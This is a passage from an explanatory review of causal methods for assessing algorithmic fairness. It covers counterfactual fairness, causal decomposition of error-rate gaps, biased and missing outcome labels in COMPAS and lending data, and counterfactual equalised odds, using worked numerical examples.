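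The sign of the direct part can be misread. In *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) work through an example with five women who should be hired. With each woman's other inputs set to the values they would have if she were a man, the classifier would hire four of the women if their sex was entered as female and three if it was entered as male, so the direct part is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Makhlouf and colleagues interpret this as a higher error rate for women, but hiring these women is correct, so the classifier makes fewer errors when their sex is entered as female.

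More seriously, the parts depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who are both married and on a high income, and marriage again determines income. If the marital status the lender sees changes first, the decision stays the same until income changes too, so the whole gap of 1 is indirect. If income changes first, the whole gap is direct. Zhang and Bareinboim prove four versions of the formula, each with a different order, but give no reason to prefer one. In Scenario II, the direct part of the equalised-odds score is −16 points if the calculation starts from defaulters in the low-repayment group, and −68 points if it starts from defaulters in the high-repayment group.

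*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) notes that critics often treat the reversed terms as a shortcoming of such decompositions. It gives versions with a separate term for the interaction between paths, but only for gaps in overall rates, not error rates. For the lender that requires both marriage and a high income, this approach would count the whole gap as interaction, which describes the situation better than either order does.

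A reviewer also questioned the assumption that the COMPAS data have no unmeasured confounders. Neighbourhood policing, for instance, could affect both prior convictions and later arrests. This is a strong objection to any attempt to separate the indirect part from the spurious part. It matters less for the direct parts that Zhang and Bareinboim published, because those classifiers used only race, age and sex, and the calculation assumes little more than that race does not affect age or sex.

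The reviewer added that some of the assumptions can't be tested even by a randomised experiment. Nobody can observe both whether a person reoffends as a white defendant and what criminal record the same person would have had as a black defendant. The published reviews include no reply to this objection or to the objections about confounding and signs.

A third reviewer argued that the training procedure learns a classifier for an imaginary fair population and then tests it on the real one. This seems mistaken, since the limits restrict the classifier and don't change the population. The reviewer also asked, more reasonably, why all three parts should be small. The method can enforce a decision about which parts to limit, but people have to make that decision, just as they have to choose which causal paths are acceptable.

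### Related methods and recent applications

Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, divide a gap among individual paths, so that a path through income and a path through education each have their own figure. They use Shapley values, which average a path's contribution over different orders of the paths, so they don't have to choose a single order. In the example with marriage and income, a plain average would give each path half of the gap. The method extends to equalised odds, where it includes paths that conditioning on the outcome opens. It can also be used when the direction of some arrows in the graph is unknown.

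Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, explain gaps in error rates without splitting them by causal path. They reweight the test data so each group has the same mix of characteristics, then compare the rates again. If the characteristics predict the outcome the same way in every group and the gap disappears, the gap came from the different mix rather than from a model that works worse for one group. This method requires fewer counterfactual assumptions, but it does not show whether group membership caused the different mix.

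Recent applications mostly split gaps in decisions or outcomes, not in error rates. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) studies mortgage applications in New York State in 2022, where lenders' refusal rates differed by 7.9 percentage points between racial groups. It attributes 1.9 points to a direct effect of race and 6.1 to indirect effects (figures are rounded). The largest indirect contributions are 2.4 points through debt-to-income ratios, 1.6 through credit scores and 1.4 through income. An equivalent study of error rates would require knowing which refused applicants would have repaid.

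The results can also depend heavily on the graph. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026), a study of heart-failure data, the indirect effect was −4.48% with one graph and +5.03% with another. Only one variable was a mediator in both graphs. Even with an agreed graph, the data may not determine exact values. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) therefore calculates bounds on the direct, indirect and spurious effects of race on recidivism scores.

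## Which criterion follows from which causal graph

Some researchers think a causal graph can help with choosing a fairness criterion as well as with dividing an error-rate gap into causal parts. The division alone does not show that error rates were the right thing to compare. They argue that demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration conflict because each suits data that arose in a different way, so anyone who knows how the data arose can tell which criterion to use. They start from a definition of fairness for individuals rather than groups.

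### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one with a different protected attribute. Write Ŷ(a) for the prediction someone would get if we set A to a and let everything that A affects change with it. For every person with features x and attribute a, the definition requires

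Pr(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′.

The calculation has three steps: infer the person's unrecorded traits from the record, change A, and work out the new features and prediction. In the old credit rating from the first section, the clerks marked single people down, so X = A + M, where M is thrift and A is 1 for married people and −1 for single people. A single applicant with a rating of 0.5 must have a thrift of 1.5, so they would have had a rating of 2.5 if married. A lender who scores people at X/2 fails the test, because this applicant's score would rise from 0.25 to 1.25. A lender who uses X − A passes, because the score is 1.5 either way.

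Kusner and colleagues give an example with the same graph. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race. In a linear model, adding race as a predictor corrects this.

A predictor is always counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that A does not affect. If group membership affects repayment, even a perfect forecast of repayment is not counterfactually fair, although it satisfies equalised odds. Both lenders' scores in Scenarios I and II are not counterfactually fair either, with or without the correction for equalised odds, because A affects all of them. Counterfactual fairness is also stricter than requiring A to have no average effect. If being married would win loans for half of the applicants and lose them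 for the other half, the approval rate might not change, but the lender would still be treating individuals differently because of marriage.

To apply the definition, an analyst needs equations for how each feature arises, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments generally cannot confirm these equations. They illustrated the method with a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam, race and sex. A model using all four inputs had a typical error of 0.873. One fair version inferred each student's underlying "knowledge" and had an error of 0.929. Another used only the part of the earlier grades and exam score that race and sex did not explain, and had an error of 0.918.

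### Is it demographic parity under another name?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness is nearly equivalent to demographic parity. If the two were fully equivalent, nobody would need the structural equations.

Half of their argument is sound if people's unrecorded traits have the same distribution in every group. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, single people would receive the same predictions if they were married. Married people have the same mix of unrecorded traits, so they receive the same mix of predictions, and approval rates are equal. Bhadane and colleagues proved the same result for the Berkeley admissions, assuming no hidden common causes. The basic definition therefore counts a difference in admission rates as unfair even if it arises entirely from applicants' choice of department.

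For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as the unrecorded trait. Changing A then leaves the trait, and so the prediction, unchanged. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that a number computed from the data does not become a cause just because an analyst labels it one. (Silva is a co-author of the original definition.)

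To adapt his counterexample to lending, suppose each applicant has two possible credit ratings, one if married and one if single, and the lender approves everyone whose rating is above the median for their own marital status. It approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds. If applicants would rank the same whether married or single, changing someone's marital status never changes the decision. If marriage would reverse the ranking, changing it always does. We see only one of each person's two ratings, so the records are the same in both cases, and even a randomised experiment could not distinguish them.

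Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated part of this objection. They cite a proof that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model, and say their own result applies when analysts may choose the model. That makes their theorem correct but not very useful, since an applicant wants to know what would have happened in the real world.

Their experiments on the law-school data raise a more practical doubt. Two simple methods that equalise the groups' distributions of predictions had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, slightly lower than the 0.936 of the version based on inferred knowledge. The version based on unexplained marks was more accurate, at 0.908, but clearly failed demographic parity. Silva answers that such a failure only means the fitted causal model was wrong. That defends the definition but also shows how easily someone can apply it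 and get an unfair predictor.

The sound half of the argument also requires that nothing causes A. If A is marital status, and age affects both marriage and repayment, a lender can use age and remain counterfactually fair, because marrying would not change anyone's age. But it will approve married and unmarried applicants at different rates.

### Three flaws in the records

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) accept counterfactual fairness as the goal and look for a criterion that can detect it in ordinary data. They find counterfactual fairness intuitive and close to how American courts reason. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death-penalty case, the Supreme Court held that a disparity between groups was not enough to prove discrimination without evidence that race had played a part.

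Their answer depends on why A and Y are correlated in the data. An example illustrates the three cases they consider. Suppose there are 1,000 married and 1,000 single applicants, and 500 in each group would repay. In both groups, 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters are thrifty. Marriage does not affect thrift, so a lender that approves exactly the thrifty applicants is using a counterfactually fair rule. With complete and accurate records, the rule would also satisfy demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration.

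Now suppose the records have one of these flaws:

- Mismeasured labels: clerks record 300 of the 500 married defaulters as having repaid.
- Selection on the outcome: the archive loses the files of 375 of the 500 married defaulters.
- Selection on the predictors: the archive loses the files of 375 of the 500 married people who are not thrifty.

In each case, assume the errors or losses are otherwise random. The table shows what an auditor would find, with married applicants first.

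| | Mismeasured labels | Selection on the outcome | Selection on the predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of repayment | 80% / 50% | 80% / 50% | 68% / 50% |
| Approved | 50% / 50% | 68% / 50% | 80% / 50% |
| True positive rate | 57.5% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 94% / 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 50% / 20% |
| Repayers among the approved | 92% / 80% | 94% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
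| Repayers among the refused | 68% / 20% | 50% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| Criterion that holds | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |

The lender follows the same fair rule in every case. Each flaw makes the groups' base rates differ, so the criteria can no longer all hold, and the kind of flaw determines which one still does. Anthis and Veitch proved that, under their assumptions, a predictor is counterfactually fair in each case if and only if it meets the matching criterion.

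### Tracing the paths

The result for equalised odds follows from the blocking rule. B stands for the inputs that marriage (A) does not affect, such as thrift, and S for whether the archive kept the file. Under selection on the outcome, the graph is B → Y → S ← A. Marriage may also affect other inputs, such as whether the applicant has a joint bank account (J), which adds the arrow A → J.

The auditor sees only the files that survived, and so always conditions on S. Since S is a collider, this opens the path between B and A. Thrift and marriage, which are unrelated among all applicants, become related in the archive, and demographic parity fails. If the auditor also conditions on Y, the path closes, because Y mediates between B and S. Thrift is then independent of marriage among people with the same outcome, so any predictor based on B alone satisfies equalised odds. Such a predictor fails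 calibration because the path from Y to A runs through S, not B, so conditioning on the prediction cannot block it.

To prove the converse, suppose the lender also uses J. The path A → J → Ŷ does not pass through Y, so conditioning on Y leaves it open. Under faithfulness, A and Ŷ are then correlated given Y, so equalised odds fails. A predictor that satisfies equalised odds must therefore rely on B alone, which makes it counterfactually fair.

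With mismeasured labels, the path from thrift to marriage is B → true outcome → recorded outcome ← A. The recorded outcome is a collider, so the path is blocked unless we condition on it, and demographic parity holds. With selection on the predictors, the graph is Y ← B → S ← A, and conditioning on B separates Y from A. This gives calibration, but only if the score keeps all the information B carries about repayment. Thrift has two values in the example, so a yes-or-no decision can keep all of that information. If B were a detailed score, approvals based on a single cut-off could have unequal precision, as R* did in Scenarios I and II.

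The same reasoning covers equal opportunity, for which the auditor checks the paths only among people with Y = 1.

### The Adult-income experiment

Anthis and Veitch tested their result on Adult, a widely used set of census records for predicting income. They added an artificial protected attribute, A, and set it to 1 for a random half of the people. To make A affect the inputs, they changed the recorded race of people with A = 1 to "Other" with 80% probability. They then made three biased copies of the data, one for each kind of flaw.

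To get a counterfactually fair predictor, they first trained an ordinary one on all the inputs, including A. For each person, they ran it once with A = 1 and once with A = 0, then averaged the two predictions, weighting each by that group's share of the population. This works here because the altered race adds no information about income once A is known. The table shows the gap between the groups on each criterion.

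| | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismeasured labels | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

The matching gap is close to zero in each row, and the smallest other gap is almost 20 times the largest matching gap. This confirms that the mathematics works on realistic inputs, but it does not show that any real data set has one of these graphs, because the researchers created both the protected attribute and the flaws.

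They also tested whether fairness has to reduce accuracy. In theory, if the flaw in the biased data is selection on the predictors, the best counterfactually fair predictor on that data is also the best predictor for the unbiased population. The same holds for selection on the outcome if the overall base rate stays the same. There is no such guarantee for mismeasured labels, but they gave the fair predictor its largest advantage in the experiment. It was less accurate than the ordinary predictor on the flawed labels (77.0% compared with 82.8%) but more accurate on the correct ones (82.0% compared with 80.3%). A predictor trained on correct labels reached 86.7%, so fairness recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the bad labels. With selection on the outcome, the fair predictor's advantage on unbiased data was about one percentage point, and with selection on the predictors there was none.

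### What the assumptions exclude

The equivalence depends on three assumptions, including faithfulness, which engineers can break by tuning a predictor. Suppose punctuality predicts repayment exactly as well as thrift does in the archive that lost defaulters' files. A lender approves married applicants if they are thrifty and unmarried applicants if they are punctual. The true positive rate is 80% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so equalised odds holds. But an unmarried applicant who is thrifty and unpunctual would have received the loan if married.

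Many existing tools for enforcing group criteria, including the adjustment by Hardt and colleagues, equalise rates by treating the groups differently. Using them to enforce counterfactual fairness, as Anthis and Veitch suggest, may therefore produce a predictor that meets the matching group criterion but isn't counterfactually fair. The correspondence is safer for detecting unfairness in a predictor that hasn't been tuned to meet the group criterion.

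Another assumption is that nothing in the model causes A. Marital status violates this assumption because age affects it. Religion also violates it in an example from Baer and colleagues, in which personality affects a driver's religion, past traffic tickets and risk of an accident. An insurer that uses tickets is counterfactually fair, because changing someone's religion would not change their driving record, but it violates both demographic parity and equalised odds.

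The most restrictive assumption is that the link between A and Y is "purely spurious", meaning that once we know A, the inputs that A affects give no further information about Y. This excludes every case in which group membership changes a useful predictor, such as marriage raising income or the wealth gap in Scenario II. It also excludes COMPAS if past convictions reflect both race and a real difference in the risk of reoffending. Many of the cases people argue about are excluded because disadvantage has changed people's prospects. Anthis and Veitch name this assumption as a limitation.

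It may be impossible to tell from the data whether the assumption holds. The records in the last column of the lending table could also come from a complete archive in a world where marriage makes people thriftier. In that world, 80% of married people and 50% of single people are thrifty, and the chance of repayment is 80% for thrifty people and 20% for the rest. Calibration still holds, but if all the single applicants were married, the lender would approve 80% of them instead of 50%, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. An auditor who finds that the matching criterion is satisfied therefore has evidence of counterfactual fairness only if they already know how the data arose.

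Real records may also have several flaws at once. If the archive lost files of unthrifty married people and clerks recorded some married defaulters as repayers, the lender's fair rule would meet none of the three criteria.

### The graphical case against equalised odds

Baer and colleagues use causal graphs to reach a harsher conclusion, calling equalised odds "fundamentally unhelpful". In their main example, a credit rating lies between race and repayment, and a prediction based on the rating fails equalised odds for the same reason as the wealth score in Scenario II.

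The interest rate also affects repayment but is independent of race in this graph, so a forecast based on it alone satisfies demographic parity. However, repayment is a collider between the rating and the interest rate, so race and the interest rate become related among people with the same repayment outcome. The forecast therefore fails equalised odds.

Baer and colleagues also answer the argument that equalised odds is attractive because a perfect predictor satisfies it. Repayment depends partly on luck that nobody can forecast, such as an unexpected illness. The best a lender can do is find the signal, θ = E[Y | A, X], the expected outcome given everything the lender knows. In graphs like this one, θ generally fails equalised odds. Baer and colleagues suggest requiring the prediction to be independent of A given θ, so that people with equal prospects receive the same treatment whatever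 their group.

This alternative avoids penalising accurate forecasts, but it is too permissive. In Scenario I, the profiling lender's score and θ determine each other exactly, so the lender passes automatically. The alternative also requires knowing θ. Baer and colleagues suggest substituting the most accurate available prediction, but that prediction might involve the same profiling.

Their graphs also leave out selection. They find equalised odds natural only where the features are effects of the outcome, which they consider rare. But in Anthis and Veitch's example of the lost files, the feature (thrift) comes before the outcome (repayment), and equalised odds is still the criterion that matches counterfactual fairness. Medical data can have this form if both disease and social class affect who gets tested. The graphical critique is therefore strong for complete records, but it does not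 justify dismissing equalised odds everywhere. It is also no reply to people who compare error rates because they care about who bears the mistakes.

### Business necessity

Anthis and Veitch count every effect of A on a prediction as unfair and attribute the disagreement between criteria to flaws in the data. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the criteria disagree because they permit different effects. They call permitted effects business necessities, after the legal exception for features that a business needs. Under their rule, a permitted effect must be the same size for the prediction as for the actual outcome, and any other effect must be zero.

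Suppose marriage raises income and thereby raises the repayment rate by 30 percentage points. The average predictions for married and single people should then differ by 30 points if the lender is allowed to use income, and should be equal if it is not.

For COMPAS, Plečko and Bareinboim imagined a court that permitted only the spurious effect through age and sex. COMPAS meets the rule for that effect but breaks it for the direct and indirect effects, which are well above zero. Plečko and Bareinboim then built a replacement with a direct effect of −0.7 points and an indirect effect of 0.3, neither distinguishable from zero, and a spurious effect of 2.8.

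The rule also explains why Plečko and Bareinboim place demographic parity and calibration at opposite ends of a spectrum. If nothing is a business necessity, all three effects must be zero, and since together they make up the whole gap in predictions, demographic parity holds. If everything is a business necessity, they say the result is predictive parity, which for a score is the same as calibration across groups. In that case, the best possible score satisfies both the rule and predictive parity, because it passes on the full effect of A on Y.

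But the rule compares only averages, and a bad predictor can match those too. In the income example, 90% of high earners and 40% of low earners repay. A lender could approve people by lottery, giving each high earner a 90% chance and each low earner a 40% chance. It would approve 80% of married people and 50% of single people, and the whole gap would run through income, as it does for repayment. Yet 85% of approved married people would repay, compared with 58% of approved single people. The spectrum between the two criteria therefore describes how much of the gap a prediction reproduces, while calibration also requires the lender to use its information well.

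Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, try to remove the conflict by changing what the criteria compare. Their versions compare two imaginary worlds instead of two groups. Decision-makers perceive everyone as belonging to group 0 in one world and to group 1 in the other. They report that these causal versions do not fundamentally conflict. This is true if perception does not affect the outcome, because base rates are then equal in both worlds and the impossibility theorem does not apply. But if perception affects the outcome, the base rates differ and the same algebra produces the same conflict.

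### What remains a moral choice

Even with an agreed graph and accurate records, the lender has to decide whether income is an acceptable reason for approving more married people. Basic counterfactual fairness rules this out, while business necessity may allow it. Plečko and Bareinboim leave the decision to society and the law, and Baer and colleagues want the criterion to vary with the case.

Someone must also choose the protected attributes. Counterfactual fairness lets a lender use the causes of A, so if A is the applicant's race, the lender could penalise applicants for their mother's race unless that is protected too. Kusner and colleagues think it normally should be, and Silva stresses that no automated procedure can make this choice.

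Silva also considers what happens after a loan decision. If customers are prejudiced against a business owner, their prejudice will not lower a counterfactually fair score, but it will still make the business more likely to fail. A bank might argue that refusing the loan protects the owner from debt. Silva replies that this assumes the owner must bear most of the cost of failure, and suggests that public funds, charities or tax incentives for banks could cover part of it.

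## When the recorded outcome is biased or missing

Equalised odds and equal opportunity compare people who have the same outcome Y, so an audit based on them depends on accurate and complete records of Y. If clerks have recorded some defaulters as repayers, the lender can check its accounts. But a court has no record of crimes that nobody reported, and a lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

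### Unrecorded offences

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 300 who offend within two years. A tool flags 80% of the offenders and 20% of the non-offenders in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. The police record the offences of 80% of offenders in group 0 and 40% in group 1, regardless of what the tool predicted. An auditor who has only the police records counts anyone without a recorded offence as a non-offender.

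| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded offenders | 240 | 120 |
| Recorded offenders flagged | 192 | 96 |
| Measured true positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| People with no recorded offence | 760 | 880 |
| Actual non-offenders flagged | 140 | 140 |
| Unrecorded offenders flagged | 48 | 144 |
| Measured false positive rate | 24.7% | 32.3% |

The auditor finds a gap of 7.6 points that doesn't exist. Many of the apparent false positives in group 1 are offenders whom the tool flagged correctly. If h is the share of offenders among people with no record,

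measured FPR = FPR + h × (TPR − FPR).

Here h is 7.9% in group 0 and 20.5% in group 1. The group with more thorough policing therefore looks better treated than it is.

A court that tries to close this false gap can make the tool's true error rates unequal. For example, it could keep 97.3% of the flags in group 0 and add flags to 10.9% of the unflagged people in that group. The measured rates would then be 80% and 32.3% in both groups, so the tool would pass the audit. But it would flag 28.2% of the actual non-offenders in group 0, compared with 20% in group 1.

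Recording rates can differ a good deal between groups. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that policing explains little of the difference in arrests. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, found that the Internal Revenue Service audits black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, even though it selects returns without knowing anyone's race. If it doesn't audit a false return, it may never learn that the return is false. In medicine, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) uses the term "disparate censorship"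 when doctors test some groups less often and records count untested patients as healthy.

### Hidden reoffenders in the COMPAS data

Fogliato and colleagues asked how unrecorded reoffending might change ProPublica's findings. To keep the problem simple, they assumed that the police make no false arrests and miss no reoffending by black defendants. They also supposed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would make the two groups' true reoffending rates equal. They didn't assume anything about how COMPAS had rated these people, so each true error rate has a range of possible values. The last column shows the results of applying their formulas to ProPublica's counts.

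| | Black defendants | White defendants, as recorded | White defendants, with hidden reoffenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% | 4.6% to 29.2% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | 36.6% to 59.9% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

Both gaps in error rates remain no matter which people reoffended without being recorded. This weakens the argument that the gaps only reflect different base rates, because the true base rates are equal in this case.

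The true gaps can't both be smaller than the recorded ones. The true false positive rate for white defendants is higher than the recorded rate only if COMPAS rated fewer than about 23% of the hidden reoffenders medium or high. Their true false negative rate is lower than the recorded rate only if COMPAS rated more than about 52% of the hidden reoffenders medium or high. If it rated hidden reoffenders the same way as known ones, the white false positive rate would be 16.3%, and the false positive gap would grow from 21 points to 29.

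Measured racial disparities can also depend on which record is used as the outcome. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) followed defendants with a low COMPAS rating and found that the rearrest rate was up to 6.5 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white defendants. When the study counted returns to custody instead, it found no racial difference.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) applies the same concern to accuracy. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai enforced demographic parity on models trained with the COMPAS data, accuracy fell by 31% for black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. They argue that this is not necessarily a loss to society, because the models predicted rearrest rather than crime. This is a fair objection to the usual measure, but it doesn't establish that society loses nothing, since nobody knows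 how well either version predicts actual offending. They also estimate that being black raises a defendant's risk score by 12% to 19%, but this assumes that the data contain every other relevant difference between defendants, and the data leave out most of COMPAS's questionnaire.

### Testing audits against correct labels

Image researchers can test how far flawed labels mislead an audit by corrupting the labels and keeping the correct ones for comparison. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) did this with software that outlines parts of an image. On a set of celebrity photographs, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4 points to 10.0, which an auditor would have reported as progress, but the true gap grew from 5.5 points to 17.0.

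*False Confidence* (2026) found a different problem in an audit of software that outlines the bones in neck scans. Some of the reference labels came from another program that had learned from the same expert labels as the software under test, so the two programs tended to agree. Using the automated labels overstated accuracy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale and could reverse the conclusion about fairness. When tested against the experts' labels, the software was fair across sex, race and age.

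Biased labels also harm training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and found that this distorted the group's true positive rate considerably more than reducing its share of the training data did. Even with weak label noise, training without any of that group's records could be better.

Enforcing a fairness criterion doesn't reliably correct for bias in the recorded outcome. In simulations by Baumann, constraints on error rates failed to remove the gaps in true error rates between groups. Demographic parity removed them only when the bias shifted the recorded outcome by a constant amount for one group.

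### Outcomes that depend on the decision

In lending, the usual problem is that the outcome is missing. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 (4.2%) ended in default. If the bank had accepted everyone, the default rate could have been anything from 1.7%, if all the refused applicants had repaid, to 61%, if none had. Statisticians have methods for guessing what refused applicants would have done, but the paper concludes that this bank's data can't determine the answer.

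Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal opportunity always appears to hold if an auditor leaves out refused applicants. Everyone left in the data was approved, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group. The invented lender would pass this audit, although it approves 90% of married repayers and 72% of single ones.

Using a model to fill in the missing outcomes can also hide the gap. Suppose the lender's model correctly predicts that 80 of the refused married applicants would have repaid, but predicts 40 for the refused single applicants when the correct number is 140. The measured true positive rates are then 720/800 and 360/400, which are both 90%. The 18-point gap disappears although the lender has changed no decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that an algorithm trained to reduce the measured gap may exploit errors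 like this one. Their own algorithm limits the likely size of such errors and sometimes approves people it would otherwise refuse, to learn whether they repay. In partly simulated tests, it was about as fair as an algorithm that knew every outcome.

Detention also changes the outcome. A detained defendant can't reoffend outside jail, so the record shows Y = 0. If a tool correctly identifies someone as dangerous and a judge detains that person, the auditor counts the prediction as a false positive.

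### Equalised odds under a fixed decision

Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, avoid this problem by comparing what people would have done under one fixed decision. Let D = 0 mean that nobody intervenes, for example because a judge releases the defendant, and let Y⁰ be the outcome that would follow. A prediction satisfies counterfactual equalised odds if it is independent of A given Y⁰:

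Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y⁰ = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y⁰ = y) for y = 0 and y = 1.

For a lender, the fixed decision would be to approve the loan. This approach imagines changing only the decision, so nobody has to say what a person's life would have been like as a member of another race. Counterfactual fairness has a similar name but imagines changing the person's protected attribute.

Mishler and colleagues give an example about tutoring. Suppose 400 of 1,000 minority students and 200 of 1,000 majority students would fail without a tutor. The school gave tutors to 60% of these minority students and 40% of these majority students. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose tutoring always works. The records then show only 160 minority and 120 majority students failing.

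A tool trained on these records flags 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed, in both groups, so it satisfies ordinary equalised odds. But of the students who would fail without a tutor, it flags 152 of 400 in the minority (38%) and 104 of 200 in the majority (52%). It misses more minority students because the school had helped more of them, which made them look as if they never needed help. If the school follows the tool, the share of minority students in need who get a tutor drops from 60% to 38%. In the original simulation, minority students lose out in this way whenever tutoring rescues more than about half of the students who would otherwise fail.

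### Estimating and equalising the counterfactual rates

To enforce the criterion, Mishler and colleagues adapt the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. A linear program again chooses four probabilities for keeping or changing predictions, but it now limits the gaps in counterfactual error rates and minimises errors in predicting Y⁰. Since nobody observes Y⁰ for detained defendants, its coefficients have to be estimated under three assumptions:

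- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the decision actually made, and one person's detention doesn't affect whether another person reoffends.
- Positivity: every type of defendant has some chance of release.
- Ignorability: among defendants with the same group, prediction and recorded characteristics, the decision to detain is unrelated to Y⁰.

Under these assumptions, released defendants show what similar detained ones would have done. Let μ₀ be the estimated chance that a defendant of a given type reoffends if released, and π the estimated chance of detention. Mishler and colleagues replace each person's unknown outcome with

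φ = μ₀ + (1 − D)(Y − μ₀)/(1 − π).

For a detained defendant, φ equals μ₀. For a released defendant, φ adds a correction for the error in μ₀. If only a quarter of similar defendants were released, that error is multiplied by four, because each released defendant represents four similar defendants. Errors in μ₀ and π affect the result mainly through their product, so the method can work well even if both estimates are only fairly accurate.

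Mishler and colleagues tried the method on 5,278 defendants from the COMPAS data. The records don't show who was released before trial, so they counted anyone who left jail within three days as released. They set a limit of 5 points on each gap.

| | Black defendants, COMPAS | White defendants, COMPAS | Black defendants, adjusted | White defendants, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 43% | 24% | 39% | 42% |
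| Counterfactual false negative rate | 30% | 53% | 36% | 41% |

The published table appears to swap the labels on the two gaps, but the rates are clear. The adjustment changed 9% of the predictions and raised the overall error rate from 36% to 39%. The gaps on new data were 3 and 5 points, though the confidence intervals include gaps of 10 or 12 points.

Most of the change came from treating white defendants worse. The method changed 23% of their low ratings to high, and their false positive rate rose by 18 points, while the rate for black defendants fell by only 4. This is levelling down again, and estimating the right outcome does not prevent it.

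The unadjusted rates are close to those that ProPublica calculated from the raw records, so allowing for detention hardly changes the diagnosis. That may be because the correction used only sex, age, prior crimes and the seriousness of the charge. Mishler and colleagues offer the analysis as an illustration and draw no strong conclusions about COMPAS. The outcome is still rearrest, and although counterfactual equalised odds accounts for outcomes that detention prevented, it does not account for offences that the police failed to record.

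In a second test, they used more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. They removed the calls that were almost certain to be investigated, about 20% of the total, because including them would have violated positivity. Their predictor was already nearly fair, with gaps of 2 and 9 points. When they limited the gaps to 1 point, the method flagged every call if missed cases counted as more than twice as bad as false alarms, and almost none if false alarms counted as more than 1.5 times as bad as missed cases. Both results satisfy the criterion, but neither would help anyone decide which families to investigate.

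### If the decision-maker knew more

Ignorability fails if a judge detains people because of something that isn't in the data, such as their behaviour in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) replaces the assumption with a limit on how much outcomes may differ between selected and unselected people whose records look the same. This gives a range for each error rate instead of a single figure.

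Suppose the invented lender estimates that 32% of refused married applicants and 22.4% of refused single ones would have repaid. If each estimate could be wrong by up to 5 points, the true positive rate is between 88.6% and 91.4% for married applicants and between 67.8% and 76.8% for single ones, a gap of at least 11.8 points. The gap could disappear only if at least one estimate were wrong by 13.3 points or more. Rambachan and colleagues call this the "breakdown" level, and people who know the lender's business can judge whether errors that large are plausible. Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loans from a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences, the bank's credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes.

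An auditor who can't defend any such limit can still test whether another algorithm could be more accurate for both groups without being less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) give this test in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, along with a way to construct the better algorithm if the current one fails. This could help in American discrimination cases, where an employer may have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative if one exists. But fairness here means demographic parity, which doesn't depend on outcomes. For other measures, including error rates, they can determine the best available trade-offs only by assuming that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to have a good outcome whether or not it was observed.

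## What can be concluded when the graph is unknown

Dividing a gap between groups into causal parts and judging which paths are acceptable both require a causal graph, and several graphs may fit the same records equally well. An auditor with complete and accurate records can therefore still reach the wrong conclusion by drawing an arrow in the graph in the wrong direction.

### One set of records, two direct effects

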